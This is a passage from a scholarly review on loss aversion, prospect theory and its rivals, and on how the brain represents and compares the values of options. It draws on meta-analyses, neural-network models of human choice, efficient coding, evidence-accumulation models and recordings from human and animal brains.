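The evidence for loss aversion, λ, comes from experiments other than the 1979 questions, which do not measure it. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Two earlier meta-analyses, described in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), found lower values. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart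 estimated λ at 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles that mix gains and losses. Neumann and Böckenholt estimated it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands.

Averaging many estimates reduces their random errors but not an error that most of them share. If experimenters usually offer a wider range of gains than of losses, or leave a general dislike of gambling out of the choice rule, the average λ will be too high however many studies it includes. Brown and colleagues found that few features of a study's design were substantially related to its λ, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could only check the features they had recorded.

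Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that the evidence does not support the claim that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains, and that researchers should study when they do. Simonson and Kivetz criticized the paper, as did Higgins and Liberman, but both pairs agreed that loss aversion is less firmly established than most researchers assume. Simonson and Kivetz thought Gal and Rucker's conclusion was overstated but also wanted researchers to treat loss aversion as dependent on circumstances. Higgins and Liberman defended a broader principle, that a reference point makes people more sensitive to changes around it. Gal and Rucker answered both in *Loss Aversion, Intellectual Inertia, and a Call for a More Contrarian Science* (2018). The remaining disagreement is mostly about how general the effect is. For brain research, this means that a region that responds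 twice as strongly to losses in one experiment may not do so in the next, even in the same person.

### Searching for a better theory by machine

Two people developed prospect theory using a few dozen questions. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) looked for improvements to it automatically. They collected choices on 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, and paid participants according to one gamble they had chosen. They then trained neural networks to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble.

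Each network could represent only one family of theories. The network for expected utility theory, for example, could learn any curve for the value of money but had to use the stated probabilities unchanged. The best network in a family therefore shows how well any theory of that kind could predict choices. The table gives the share of new problems in which each of these networks correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

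| Family of theories | What the network could learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any curve for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any curve for money and any curve for probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, combined according to the gambles on offer | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

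Over a thousand new problems, adding a probability curve to expected utility theory gives about 9 more correct predictions, and removing all restrictions gives another 25. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 published theories, and none predicted choices better than prospect theory. The later, cumulative version of prospect theory did better than the simpler version with little data and slightly worse with a lot.

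Most of the remaining improvement came from context. In prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. The networks predicted choices much better when the value of an outcome could depend on the outcomes of both gambles. Peterson and colleagues captured most of this improvement with the mixture model, which has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. The mix of utility curves depended mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes and on how much the outcomes varied. If one gamble was better in every outcome, the model did not use the curves and predicted that people would choose the worse gamble a small, fixed share of the time.

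The model keeps the terms of prospect theory but makes their strength depend on the problem. A λ measured with coin tosses would then describe the tosses as well as the person. Because the networks learned from the choices of groups, the mixture could reflect different kinds of people instead of changes within each person. Peterson and colleagues therefore adjusted the model to individual participants. Its mean squared error on new choices was 0.058, slightly lower than the 0.063 for prospect theory.

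None of these networks describes what happens in the brain. The most accurate one is also the hardest to interpret, and *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues that in some cases no practical method can turn an accurate model into an interpretable one of similar accuracy. The other rivals to prospect theory propose a mechanism and derive the choices from it.

### Noisy perception of numbers

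Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain caution about small gambles without assuming a curved utility function. They propose that the brain represents amounts of money imprecisely, much as it represents brightness or length, and that people make the best decisions they can with this imprecise information.

Suppose that an amount X produces an internal signal r equal to ln X plus random noise with standard deviation ν. On this logarithmic scale, $10 and $20 are as far apart as $50 and $100. The chooser also knows roughly which amounts are usual. If the logarithms of the usual amounts have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best guess at ln X is

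βr + (1 − β)μ, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

The guess falls between the signal and the usual amount. With no noise, β is 1 and the chooser relies on the signal alone. If the noise is half as large as the spread of usual amounts, β is 0.8.

Suppose the chooser must decide between a certain $10 and an even chance of $20, when amounts around $15 are usual. With a β of 0.8, the average guess is $10.85 for the $10 and $18.88 for the $20, leaving out a small correction that multiplies every guess by the same number. Both guesses are pulled towards $15, which makes the ratio between them smaller than the ratio between the true amounts. Half of $18.88 is $9.44, which is less than $10.85, so the certain $10 looks better even though the two options have the same expected value.

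In general, the chooser takes a gamble with a chance p of winning X over a certain amount C when p times the guess for X is greater than the guess for C. The parts that depend on μ cancel, which leaves this condition for accepting the gamble more than half the time:

X/C > p^(−1/β)

When p is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the prize has to be about 2.4 times the certain amount before the chooser takes the gamble, whereas a person who maximised expected value would accept anything above 2 times. Yet the chooser is trying to win as much money as possible and has no dislike of risk.

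The same noise makes the choices partly random. The probability of accepting is

P(accept) = Φ[(ln(X/C) + ln(p)/β) / (ν√2)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More noise makes this curve flatter, and it also lowers β and so raises the prize that the person requires. People who choose less consistently should therefore also be more cautious, provided that they have the same expectations about amounts.

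Only this link between caution and inconsistency distinguishes the theory from an ordinary utility curve. A person who has the utility function x^α and takes probabilities at face value accepts when X/C is greater than p^(−1/α). If α equals β, this threshold matches the theory's for every gamble of this kind, so a researcher who looked only at average choices could not tell a curved utility function from a noisy sense of number.

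The theory also predicts the reflection effect. If the same person chooses between losing $10 for certain and an even chance of losing $20, they perceive the certain loss as $10.85 and the gamble's expected loss as $9.44, so they gamble. But noise alone does not explain loss aversion. In an even toss between a gain and a loss, the person shrinks both amounts by the same rule and tends to accept whenever the gain is larger, as someone with a λ of 1 would.

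In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw and colleagues propose that noise also affects how people represent probabilities, and from this they derive distortions like those in prospect theory. They predict that stake size affects people's attitude to risk more when they name a price for a gamble than when they choose between it and a sure amount. A fixed value function does not explain this difference.

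### The sense of number in parietal cortex

Barretto-García, de Hollander and colleagues (2023) tested the theory with brain scans in *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*. Participants judged magnitudes in a perceptual task and separately made risky choices. The researchers used scans from the perceptual task to estimate how precisely each person's parietal cortex represented number. They could do this because different patches of this region respond most strongly to different numbers, so the pattern of activity carries information about the number a person sees.

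People with more precise representations made more consistent risky choices and were less risk-averse, as the theory predicts. Precision in the perceptual task also correlated with precision in the risky choices. When the researchers presented the amounts in a noisier format, participants became more cautious.

The design avoids a weakness of most studies in this field. The brain measure comes from a task without gambles, so a region that merely registers how attractive an offer is could not have produced the result. The relation across participants is still only a correlation, and a factor such as general alertness or skill with numbers might improve both the brain representation and the choices. It is harder to explain the effect of the format by such differences between people, since the same people took part in both conditions.

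An earlier paper, *Neuroanatomy predicts individual risk attitudes*, also points to parietal cortex. It reports that people with more grey matter in part of the right posterior parietal cortex were less risk-averse. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because a region's volume does not show how precisely it represents numbers. But Williams and colleagues had found that prospect theory fit the signal in right parietal cortex better than the other theories they tested, and an imprecise representation of number could produce a similar signal.

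### Efficient coding and the weighting curve

The noise may differ between numbers. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so a brain that represents some values precisely has less capacity for others. According to Polania et al. (2019), these limits are thought to have favoured strategies that use the available capacity as efficiently as possible, an idea known as efficient coding. An efficient system represents common values more precisely than rare ones.

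A simplified example shows how this could produce the weighting curve. Suppose that 20% of the probabilities a person meets are below 10%, another 20% are above 90%, and the other 60% are in between. An internal scale from 0 to 1 that gives each group space in proportion to how often it occurs puts a 10% chance at 0.20 and a 90% chance at 0.80. If the person then treats the position on the scale as the probability, they produce the usual weighting curve, which is steep near 0% and 100% because the scale gives each percentage point the most space there.

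If only 3% of the probabilities were below 10% and 3% were above 90%, the scale would put a 10% chance at 0.03 and a 90% chance at 0.97. The curve would be S-shaped, like those of some monkeys and of the people who learned to hit targets on a touchscreen. So the same mechanism can produce either curve, depending on which probabilities the person or animal has come to expect.

Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, derive the usual curve from a fuller model, in which the chooser expects extreme probabilities more often than moderate ones. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) instead starts from the curve and shows mathematically that, if people interpret noisy internal signals as well as possible, their brains must devote the most capacity to probabilities near 0% and 100% and the least to those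 in the middle.

Frydman and Jin also tested whether the weighting curve can change. They changed which probabilities participants expected, measured those expectations, and compared how participants valued lotteries. The distortions of probability changed with the expectations, as the model predicts. A fixed weighting function cannot explain this, because it always gives the same stated probability the same weight.

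Frydman and Jin had earlier found a similar effect for amounts of money. In the experiments in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), people chose between a lottery and a guaranteed amount, and the researchers varied how often particular payoffs appeared. Participants' choices were more sensitive to the payoffs they saw often, and they took more risks when large payoffs became more common. In a follow-up task that used only numbers, they were also faster and more accurate with the numbers they saw often.

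This second task helps to rule out the possibility that people had come to like the frequent payoffs more, but its interpretation still depends on when the effect appears. Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023) point out in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)* that participants did not know the distribution of payoffs and could only learn it from the trials. If efficient coding causes the effect, it should therefore be weak in the early trials and grow as people learn. A difference present from the start would suggest another cause.

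Efficient coding, applied to money, might also explain part of loss aversion. The person imagined earlier seemed loss-averse only because the gains on offer covered a wider range than the losses.

### Similar choices without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked participants to value ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror is worth exactly $2.50 and involves no probability, so anyone who values it at more has made a mistake that neither a liking for risk nor probability weighting can explain.

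On average, people valued the lotteries and the mirrors similarly. They overvalued mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of winning and undervalued mirrors of those with a large chance. They also appeared loss-averse with mirrors that could only pay them money. Those who departed most from expected value with the mirrors also tended to do so with the lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of combining several pieces of information into one value.

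Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, blame a confusing experiment instead. They found that 75% of participants made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions, and that these participants produced the similarity between valuations of lotteries and mirrors. Participants valued a clearly worse option above a better one 5 to 10 times as often as in earlier studies. Among the 25% who made no mistakes, the median valuations of mirrors did not follow prospect theory.

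In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result disappears only because his critics looked at the median. In the same 25% of participants, the mean valuations still showed the pattern, as did statistical tests that do not depend on the shape of the distribution.

An example shows why the choice between mean and median matters. Suppose that four people in five value every mirror correctly and the fifth gives a random answer between $0 and $25. The mean valuation of 10% of $25, worth $2.50, is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50, or $4.50. For 90% of $25, worth $22.50, it is $20.50. The means look like probability weighting, although the medians are exactly right. Random errors raise the mean for values near the bottom of the scale, where there is more room for answers that are too high, and lower it for values near the top, where there is more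 room for answers that are too low.

The pattern in the means is therefore not enough to show that most people misjudge mirrors systematically. The correlation between the two tasks isn't enough either, since a confused participant is likely to make errors in both. But the same arithmetic applies to lotteries, so some of what researchers have called probability weighting may also be error. The experiment supports the possibility of a common cause, but obvious mistakes were so frequent that it is a poor guide to the size of that cause's effect.

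The dispute is partly about what prospect theory claims. The research blog Data Colada presented Oprea's paper as a claim that prospect theory explains the choices incorrectly. Oprea objects in his *Reply to Data Colada* that he did not reject the theory as a description of behaviour, and that researchers have long been unsure what it describes. If he is right, its equations could predict choices well while its parameters measured the mistakes people make with complicated options.

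### Experiments that could separate the accounts

These theories make it harder to interpret a brain signal that matches prospect theory. Earlier sections described regressors so highly correlated that a scan can barely separate them, but the regressors from these rival theories can be identical. A region whose activity follows X^0.8 could encode the utility of a prize or an estimate of its size, and no statistical test of the average response would reveal which. Likewise, the curved response to probability that Hsu and colleagues found in the striatum could reflect a preference or an efficient code inherited from an earlier stage of processing. Attention to one amount or another, which the next section covers, is another possible explanation.

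The experimenter therefore has to change something that matters in one theory and not in another.

| Change in the experiment | If value and weighting functions are fixed | If the rival account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Make the amounts harder to read | Choices become more random, but the required prize stays the same | Choices become more random and more cautious (noisy numbers) |
| Make extreme probabilities rarer, and keep some test gambles the same | The weights in the test gambles stay the same | The weights change as people learn (efficient coding) |
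| Replace a 10% chance of $25 with 10% of $25 for certain | The overvaluation disappears | The overvaluation remains (complexity) |
| Pair the same gamble with a different alternative | The gamble's value stays the same | The gamble's value changes (context) |

Behavioural versions of all four already exist, at least in part. Combining them with brain recordings would show whether the supposed value signals change in the same way as behaviour. For instance, if the striatal response to 10% of $25 for certain had the same curve as the response to a 10% chance of $25, the curve could not be a weight on risk. The experiment should include only people who understand the mirrors, or at least analyse them separately, because confusion could otherwise produce the match.

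Random variation between trials offers another test. In the theory of noisy numbers, the same $20 prize looks larger on some trials than on others. When parietal activity corresponds to a number above 20, the person should be more likely to gamble. A utility curve does not predict this link between gambling and activity in a region that represents numbers. The effect would have to remain after the researcher controlled for attention, which could alter both the brain activity and the choice.

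In *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations*, researchers disturbed the representation of number directly, using magnetic stimulation of parietal cortex. People's choices became noisier and more risk-seeking, and changed most in those whose number-related brain responses weakened most. This supports a causal role for the region, but under the simple formula, more noise should lower β and make people more cautious, not less. In the model fitted to the choices, stimulation added noise only to the representation of small amounts, which made them look larger than they were. The experiment is therefore better evidence that risky choice depends on number perception than that the equation with a single β is correct.

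## How the brain compares options and settles on one

Prospect theory and most of its rivals give each option a number and predict that people take the option with the higher number. They do not describe how the brain gets from these numbers to an action. The standard account in neuroeconomics adds three steps: the brain assigns every option a value on a single scale, compares the values, and prepares the movement that will obtain the better option.

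*Representations of Value in the Brain* explains why researchers expected to find a single scale of value in the brain. Economic models assume that people compare options on such a scale, and consistent choices require one mathematically. Since the nervous system computes decisions, abstract values should appear somewhere in it. This last step may not hold, because a shop assistant who always recommends goods in the order of a memorised list is consistent without working out what any of them is worth. A scale of value can describe the recommendations, but only as an as-if model, since the assistant doesn't use one.

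### A common scale for different goods

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from the OFC of monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B. If a drop of B is worth 1, a drop of A is worth 3. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of neurons, and the table gives the quantity each kind would follow in this example.

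| Offer | The monkey takes | Offer value cell (for B) | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell (for A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 1 B | A | 1 | 3 | On |
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 2 | 3 | On |
| 1 A or 4 B | B | 4 | 4 | Off |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 6 | 6 | Off |

The responses did not depend on which side each juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so the cells seemed to represent goods rather than actions. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes offer value as the input to the choice, and chosen juice and chosen value as its output. If cells in one region represent both the input and the output, the comparison may well take place there.

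The offer value cells are weaker evidence for a common scale than their name suggests, because a cell that registered only the amount of juice B would respond the same way. The chosen value cells are better evidence because they respond equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, although both the juice and the amount differ. But their response depends on the result of the choice, so the comparison could have happened elsewhere, and an animal's attention or eagerness might vary in the same way.

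Scanners can show whether one region of the human brain responds to many kinds of reward, though they cannot separate these types of cell. Bartra, McGuire and Kable pooled 206 fMRI studies in 2013 and found that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with subjective value, while people were deciding and when they received an outcome. This held for money and for other rewards. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists similar findings for smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes.

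Overlapping responses to money and faces do not establish a common scale, since different neurons in the same cube of tissue could respond to each. In a stricter test, people trade one reward for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites one such experiment, in which activity in the posterior part of the vmPFC and OFC varied with each person's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

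Recordings from electrodes in patients' brains have confirmed part of this account. The Paris Brain Institute's *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system* summarises a 2020 study that found value signals to be general, appearing for different kinds of item, and automatic, appearing even when people are judging something other than how much they like the item. The signals were also "quadratic", rising for items that people liked or disliked strongly. This fits the finding by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues that certainty and value raise activity in the same places.

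### How evidence builds up to a choice

If the brain simply compared two exact values, people would never choose the worse option and hard choices would take no longer than easy ones. Models of evidence accumulation account for both errors and response times. In the best-known version, the drift diffusion model, a running total x starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

dx = d·dt + σ·dW, where d = k(V₁ − V₂)

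The drift d is proportional to the difference between the two values, and k sets how strongly that difference drives the total. The second term adds random noise with strength σ. The person chooses option 1 if x reaches the upper bound, +B, and option 2 if it reaches the lower bound, −B.

The probability of choosing the better option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2dB/σ²))

and the mean time to reach either bound is (B/d)·tanh(dB/σ²). With a drift of 0.5, bounds at ±1 and noise of 1, P is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The table compares this case with three others, with time in seconds and the noise still at 1.

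| Drift | Bounds | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | ±1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | ±1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 |

A larger difference in value makes the choice faster and more accurate. Moving the bounds apart also makes it more accurate, but slower. Prospect theory has no term for time, and it predicts errors only if the researcher adds a separate rule for them.

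The formula for P is the same S-shaped rule that researchers usually add to prospect theory when they fit it to choices, so choices alone cannot show whether evidence accumulation took place. Response times add information. Suppose two people face the same difference in value. One has a drift of 0.5 and bounds at ±1, and the other has a drift of 0.25 and bounds at ±2. Both choose the better option 73% of the time, but the second person takes four times as long. A researcher who fitted only the choices would conclude that they were equally noisy and miss that the second person takes in the values less clearly and compensates by waiting.

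Response times can also help distinguish loss aversion from a general reluctance to gamble. Two people might each accept a certain toss 25% of the time for different reasons. For the first, the gain and loss balance exactly, but the total starts at −0.5, halfway to refusal, so refusals take 0.58 seconds on average and acceptances take 1.25 seconds. For the second, the total starts at zero, but the possible loss weighs enough to produce a drift of −0.55, and refusals and acceptances both take 0.91 seconds on average. A leaning that exists before the toss appears therefore shows up in the response times. If a dislike of gambling acted through the drift instead, response times would not distinguish it from loss aversion, and the researcher would have to vary the stakes to separate the two.

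In the simplest version of the model, errors take as long on average as correct choices, but people's errors are often slower when a task is hard and faster when they hurry. Fuller versions let the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial, which fits the data better but also makes it easier to fit any pattern of results. According to *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison*, both experiments and theory support evidence accumulation as a general mechanism for judging both what one sees and what one prefers.

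### Where people look

In the attentional version of the model, the option a person is looking at counts at full value and the other counts at only a fraction θ of its value. The drift is proportional to V_left − θ·V_right while the person looks left and to θ·V_left − V_right while they look right. If θ is 0.77 and the options are worth 7 and 3, the better option's advantage is 4.7 while the person looks at it and 2.4 while they look at the other.

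Accumulation is hard to observe with fMRI because most choices are over before the blood response has peaked. Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026) solved this by slowing choices down in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*. Participants chose between two lotteries whose contents they did not know. Each lottery contained three to six snack foods with different chances of being drawn. Every four to eight seconds, participants saw one food drawn from each lottery, and they could watch for as long as they liked before choosing. They had 45 minutes to make at least 60 choices and took an average of 6.4 draws per choice. They had rated all the foods beforehand, so the researchers could calculate the value of each draw separately from the total value of the earlier draws.

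The 20 participants behaved much as the model predicts. They took fewer draws when the lotteries differed more in value, and their choices followed the accumulated total as well as the last draw. The last draw had about four times the effect per unit of value. Shevlin and colleagues point out that the model produces this imbalance even if every draw counts equally, so it need not mean that people forget the earlier draws. The last draw pushed the total over the bound, so it tends to be one where random noise favoured the chosen side.

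Where people looked also predicted what they chose. A person who was otherwise indifferent and looked at the left lottery 60% of the time would choose it about 58% of the time, according to the fitted coefficient. People may look longer at what they already prefer, but Shevlin and colleagues cite other experiments in which directing people's gaze changed their choices.

In the scans, activity in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that helps prepare movements, rose with the accumulated difference between the lotteries. It rose further when participants had looked more at the better lottery. Accumulated evidence normally grows with time, so a region that responds to the time spent on a problem, or to its difficulty, can look like an accumulator. The effect of gaze is important because neither of those alternatives predicts it. The dorsolateral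 prefrontal cortex showed a similar pattern in some of the analyses.

The vmPFC did not respond as the standard account predicts. Its response to the value of the current draw just missed significance (p = 0.062). Its activity fell with the accumulated difference when the researchers ignored gaze, but rose when they weighted the difference by gaze. The striatum's response to the current draw was negative in the gaze-weighted analysis. Shevlin and colleagues suggest that some neurons in the striatum may track the value of the option the person rejects. The signs of these effects may also be unstable, because the study had 20 participants and several overlapping regressors. Participants answered by pressing a button, so the pre-SMA may accumulate evidence only for choices that end in a hand movement.

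Attention might also explain loss aversion, as Nie and colleagues proposed, if people look more at possible losses than at possible gains. Suppose that θ applies to the two amounts in a coin toss, and that a person with no other loss aversion looks at the loss 70% of the time. The loss then has a weight of 0.7 + 0.3θ and the gain a weight of 0.3 + 0.7θ. If θ is 0.77, the average that Shevlin and colleagues estimated, the apparent λ is only 1.11, and looking only at the loss would raise it to just 1.30. If θ is 0.3, as in Krajbich and colleagues' original 2010 study, looking at the loss 70% of the time would give a λ of 1.55. Gaze could therefore account for a small part of the usual λ or much of it, depending on θ, which varies widely between experiments.

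Researchers also disagree about what attention strengthens. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) sometimes asked people to pick the option they liked less, so that value could be separated from the purpose of the choice. They concluded that looking at an option strengthens whatever evidence serves the current goal. If they are right, a gaze-weighted signal is not necessarily a signal of value.

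### Values that depend on the other options

Neurons could fit values into their limited range of firing rates by divisive normalization, in which each option's response is its value divided by the total value on offer:

R₁ = V₁ / (s + V₁ + V₂ + …)

The constant s prevents division by zero and sets how strong the effect is. With s at 2 and options worth 10 and 8, the responses are 0.50 and 0.40, a difference of 0.10. Adding a third option worth 6 lowers them to 0.38 and 0.31, a difference of 0.077. If the drift is five times the difference between the responses, the person in the earlier example chooses the better of the first two options 73% of the time when there is no third option. When there is one, they choose the better option in 68% of the cases where they pick one of the first two. Under expected utility theory and prospect theory, a poor third option cannot have this effect, because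 the value of each option is calculated separately.

In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported such an effect in people and monkeys. In 2020, Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce the human result and attributed the influence of a third option to the attention it attracts. The equation may therefore describe neurons better than it describes choices.

The evidence is firmer for a related kind of scaling. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how offer value cells in monkeys adapt their sensitivity to the range of values available. A cell that can add up to 30 spikes a second would add 10 per drop of juice when offers go up to three drops, but only 5 per drop when they go up to six. If later stages compared the raw firing rates, doubling the range of one juice would halve its worth to the monkey. In the experiments, changing the range did not alter the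 monkeys' preferences, so some later stage must correct for it.

When gains cover a wider range than losses, such adaptation could produce the false sign of neural loss aversion described earlier. Walasek and colleagues found that the range seems to affect people's willingness to accept mixed gambles. The correction may therefore be incomplete for unfamiliar gambles with money, or the effect may arise at another stage.

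The value the brain assigns to an offer also depends on earlier offers. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports that, in recordings from epilepsy patients, the signal for an offer was lower if earlier offers had been large. The overall pattern of activity depended even more on this context than on the current offer's value. The same level of activity could therefore represent offers of different value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed common scale.

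### Choosing without values

In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv made a more basic objection in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*. They argued that the data can be explained without assuming that the brain normally chooses by calculating values on a common scale. Researchers infer value from choices, so any brain activity that helps produce those choices is likely to correlate with the inferred values.

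Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that people and animals learn directly what to do. Suppose a monkey has one tendency to take juice A and another to take juice B, and each outcome strengthens or weakens the tendency that led to it. If the tendency for A ends up 2 units higher and the usual S-shaped rule turns tendencies into choices, the monkey takes A 88% of the time. A neuron that tracked the tendency for A would look like a value neuron. But the choice depends only on the difference between the tendencies. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so neither number measures what a juice is worth. A person could also choose between gambles by a rule of thumb, such as taking the gamble with the better chance of winning, or the one with the larger prize if the chances are close. This rule compares probabilities and prizes separately and never combines them into a value.

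Several findings are hard to explain by learned tendencies alone. The utility curves that Stauffer and colleagues measured also predicted monkeys' choices for gambles that were not used in the measurement. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes experiments in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) responded less to an odour once the animal had drunk its fill of the matching juice. The odour still predicted the same juice, but the juice was worth less to the animal. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that random fluctuations in the activity of OFC neurons correlate with variation in monkeys' choices, and *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupts the comparison of juices.

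This evidence doesn't settle the question. An animal could learn different tendencies for when it is thirsty and when it is full, and stimulation could disrupt a comparison of tendencies just as it would a comparison of values. New combinations of familiar goods are harder for Hayden and Niv to explain, since no one can have learned in advance what to do with each. But their claim is about what the brain does by default, so they can accept that it sometimes works out a value when a task requires one. Most experiments on prospect theory do require this, because they use hundreds of unfamiliar pairs of amounts.

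Researchers also disagree about what OFC does, which is a separate question from whether values exist somewhere in the brain. Saez and colleagues recorded from the OFC of patients and found that its fast activity reflected many quantities in a gambling task. They took this as support for the idea that OFC represents the state of the task, meaning everything about the current situation that matters for the next action. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, note that theories in neuroeconomics often neglect which reward a person expects. People usually want a particular food, such as pizza or pasta, rather than an amount of value. A region could represent the pizza itself, with its value as only one of its features.

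### Recordings from many regions

Early studies looked for value in a few brain regions because experimenters could record from only a few. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories, largely overcame this limit in mice. In September 2025 it published a map of brain activity in *Nature*, based on recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas across 139 mice. Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre, for a reward of sweetened water. Activity related to the patch appeared first in the visual areas. Activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere.

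The patch was often very faint, and the odds of it appearing on each side changed from one block of trials to the next, so a mouse did better if it combined what it saw with what it expected. In a companion paper, the collaboration reported that this expectation was present in 20% to 30% of the regions it examined, from early sensory areas to those that control movement. This is hard to reconcile with a sequence in which one region finishes the decision and passes it on, although a widespread signal can also be a copy of a decision made in one place. The mice were also judging where a patch was, not what a reward was worth, so the maps apply only by analogy to the idea of a single value region.

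Earlier studies of single regions had also suggested that many brain areas represent value. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), medial prefrontal cortex, dorsomedial striatum and mediodorsal thalamus. PsyPost's *Surprisingly widespread brain activity supports economic decision making new study finds* describes recordings in people choosing between safe bets and gambles. Electrical activity in every area recorded, including the amygdala, reflected the choice, while OFC was the main area to represent risk.

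In *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value*, Zeng, Meng and colleagues (2026) used electrodes in patients to separate subjective value from the difficulty of the choice. Difficulty is closely related to certainty, which confounds the results of many scans. They measured high-gamma activity, fast fluctuations in voltage that largely follow the firing of nearby neurons. This activity reflected both value and difficulty in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the middle temporal gyrus (on the side of the brain). Value signals lasted longer in the lateral prefrontal cortex, while difficulty signals were stronger in the other two regions.

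Zeng and colleagues found that, within a region, value and difficulty signals mostly appeared at different electrode contacts. An fMRI signal averaged over both sites would mix the two, so some of the overlap that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found could come from neighbouring groups of neurons rather than one combined signal. Zeng and colleagues also found that activity rose with value and difficulty in some regions and fell in others. Their results are evidence against a single value region, but the brain could still represent values on a common scale in several regions.

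The form of the signal may also change during a decision. According to the Picower Institute's *How the brain keeps its options straight at decision time* (2026), Huidi Li, Earl Miller and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two animals. The animals saw two targets in turn, each with its value, and looked towards the one worth more. Before the choice, the neurons represented the first and second targets in nearly independent patterns. Afterwards, the patterns distinguished the chosen target from the unchosen one, whichever had appeared first. A researcher who looked for one fixed pattern of "value" throughout the trial would miss this change.

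### Opposed signals before a risky choice

In September 2026, Clara Starkweather, Edward Chang, Robert Knight and colleagues published recordings in *Nature Neuroscience* from six people who had electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) because of epilepsy or a psychiatric condition. Nautilus' *How Your Brain See-Saws between Risk and Reward* describes the task as a video game in which players walk through a maze of hallways lined with lit bombs and treasure chests. Players score points for rubies, which the chests may contain, and lose a point for each bomb that explodes. At each hallway, they have six seconds to decide whether to go in, according to Infobae's *Dos zonas del cerebro compiten entre el riesgo y la evitación* (2026).

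Activity in the medial orbital sulcus, a groove near the middle of the eyebrow, rose before players entered a hallway with bombs. Activity about two centimetres further to the side rose before they avoided such a hallway. The researchers could use these signals to predict the choice better than chance about half a second before the player moved. When a hallway had treasure and no bombs, the signal for entering became dominant almost at once. When the risks and rewards were more evenly balanced, the two signals alternated before one became dominant.

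The usual picture is that evidence builds gradually to a threshold, but NDTV quotes Knight as saying that what the team saw was "more like a switch flipping back and forth". The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because in the drift diffusion model the accumulated evidence also reverses many times during a hard decision, and it rises smoothly only when researchers average over trials. The two accounts differ in how long the signal stays near the extremes. With no drift and bounds at ±1, accumulated evidence is between −0.5 and +0.5 for three-quarters of the decision, whereas a switch would be near the extremes for most of it. Two accumulators that strongly inhibit each other can behave almost like a switch, so the recordings may be a reason to revise the model rather than reject it.

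The two signals moved in almost exact opposition, so they seem to reflect a single tendency to enter or avoid the hallway, with opposite signs in the two regions. If one region measured reward and the other danger, both signals should rise in a hallway full of chests and bombs. The signals may also come late in the decision process, since some players had probably already decided half a second before they moved. A brain scan analysis that averaged over the whole orbitofrontal cortex would cancel out the two signals, and scanners already measure this area poorly because the nearby sinuses distort the image.

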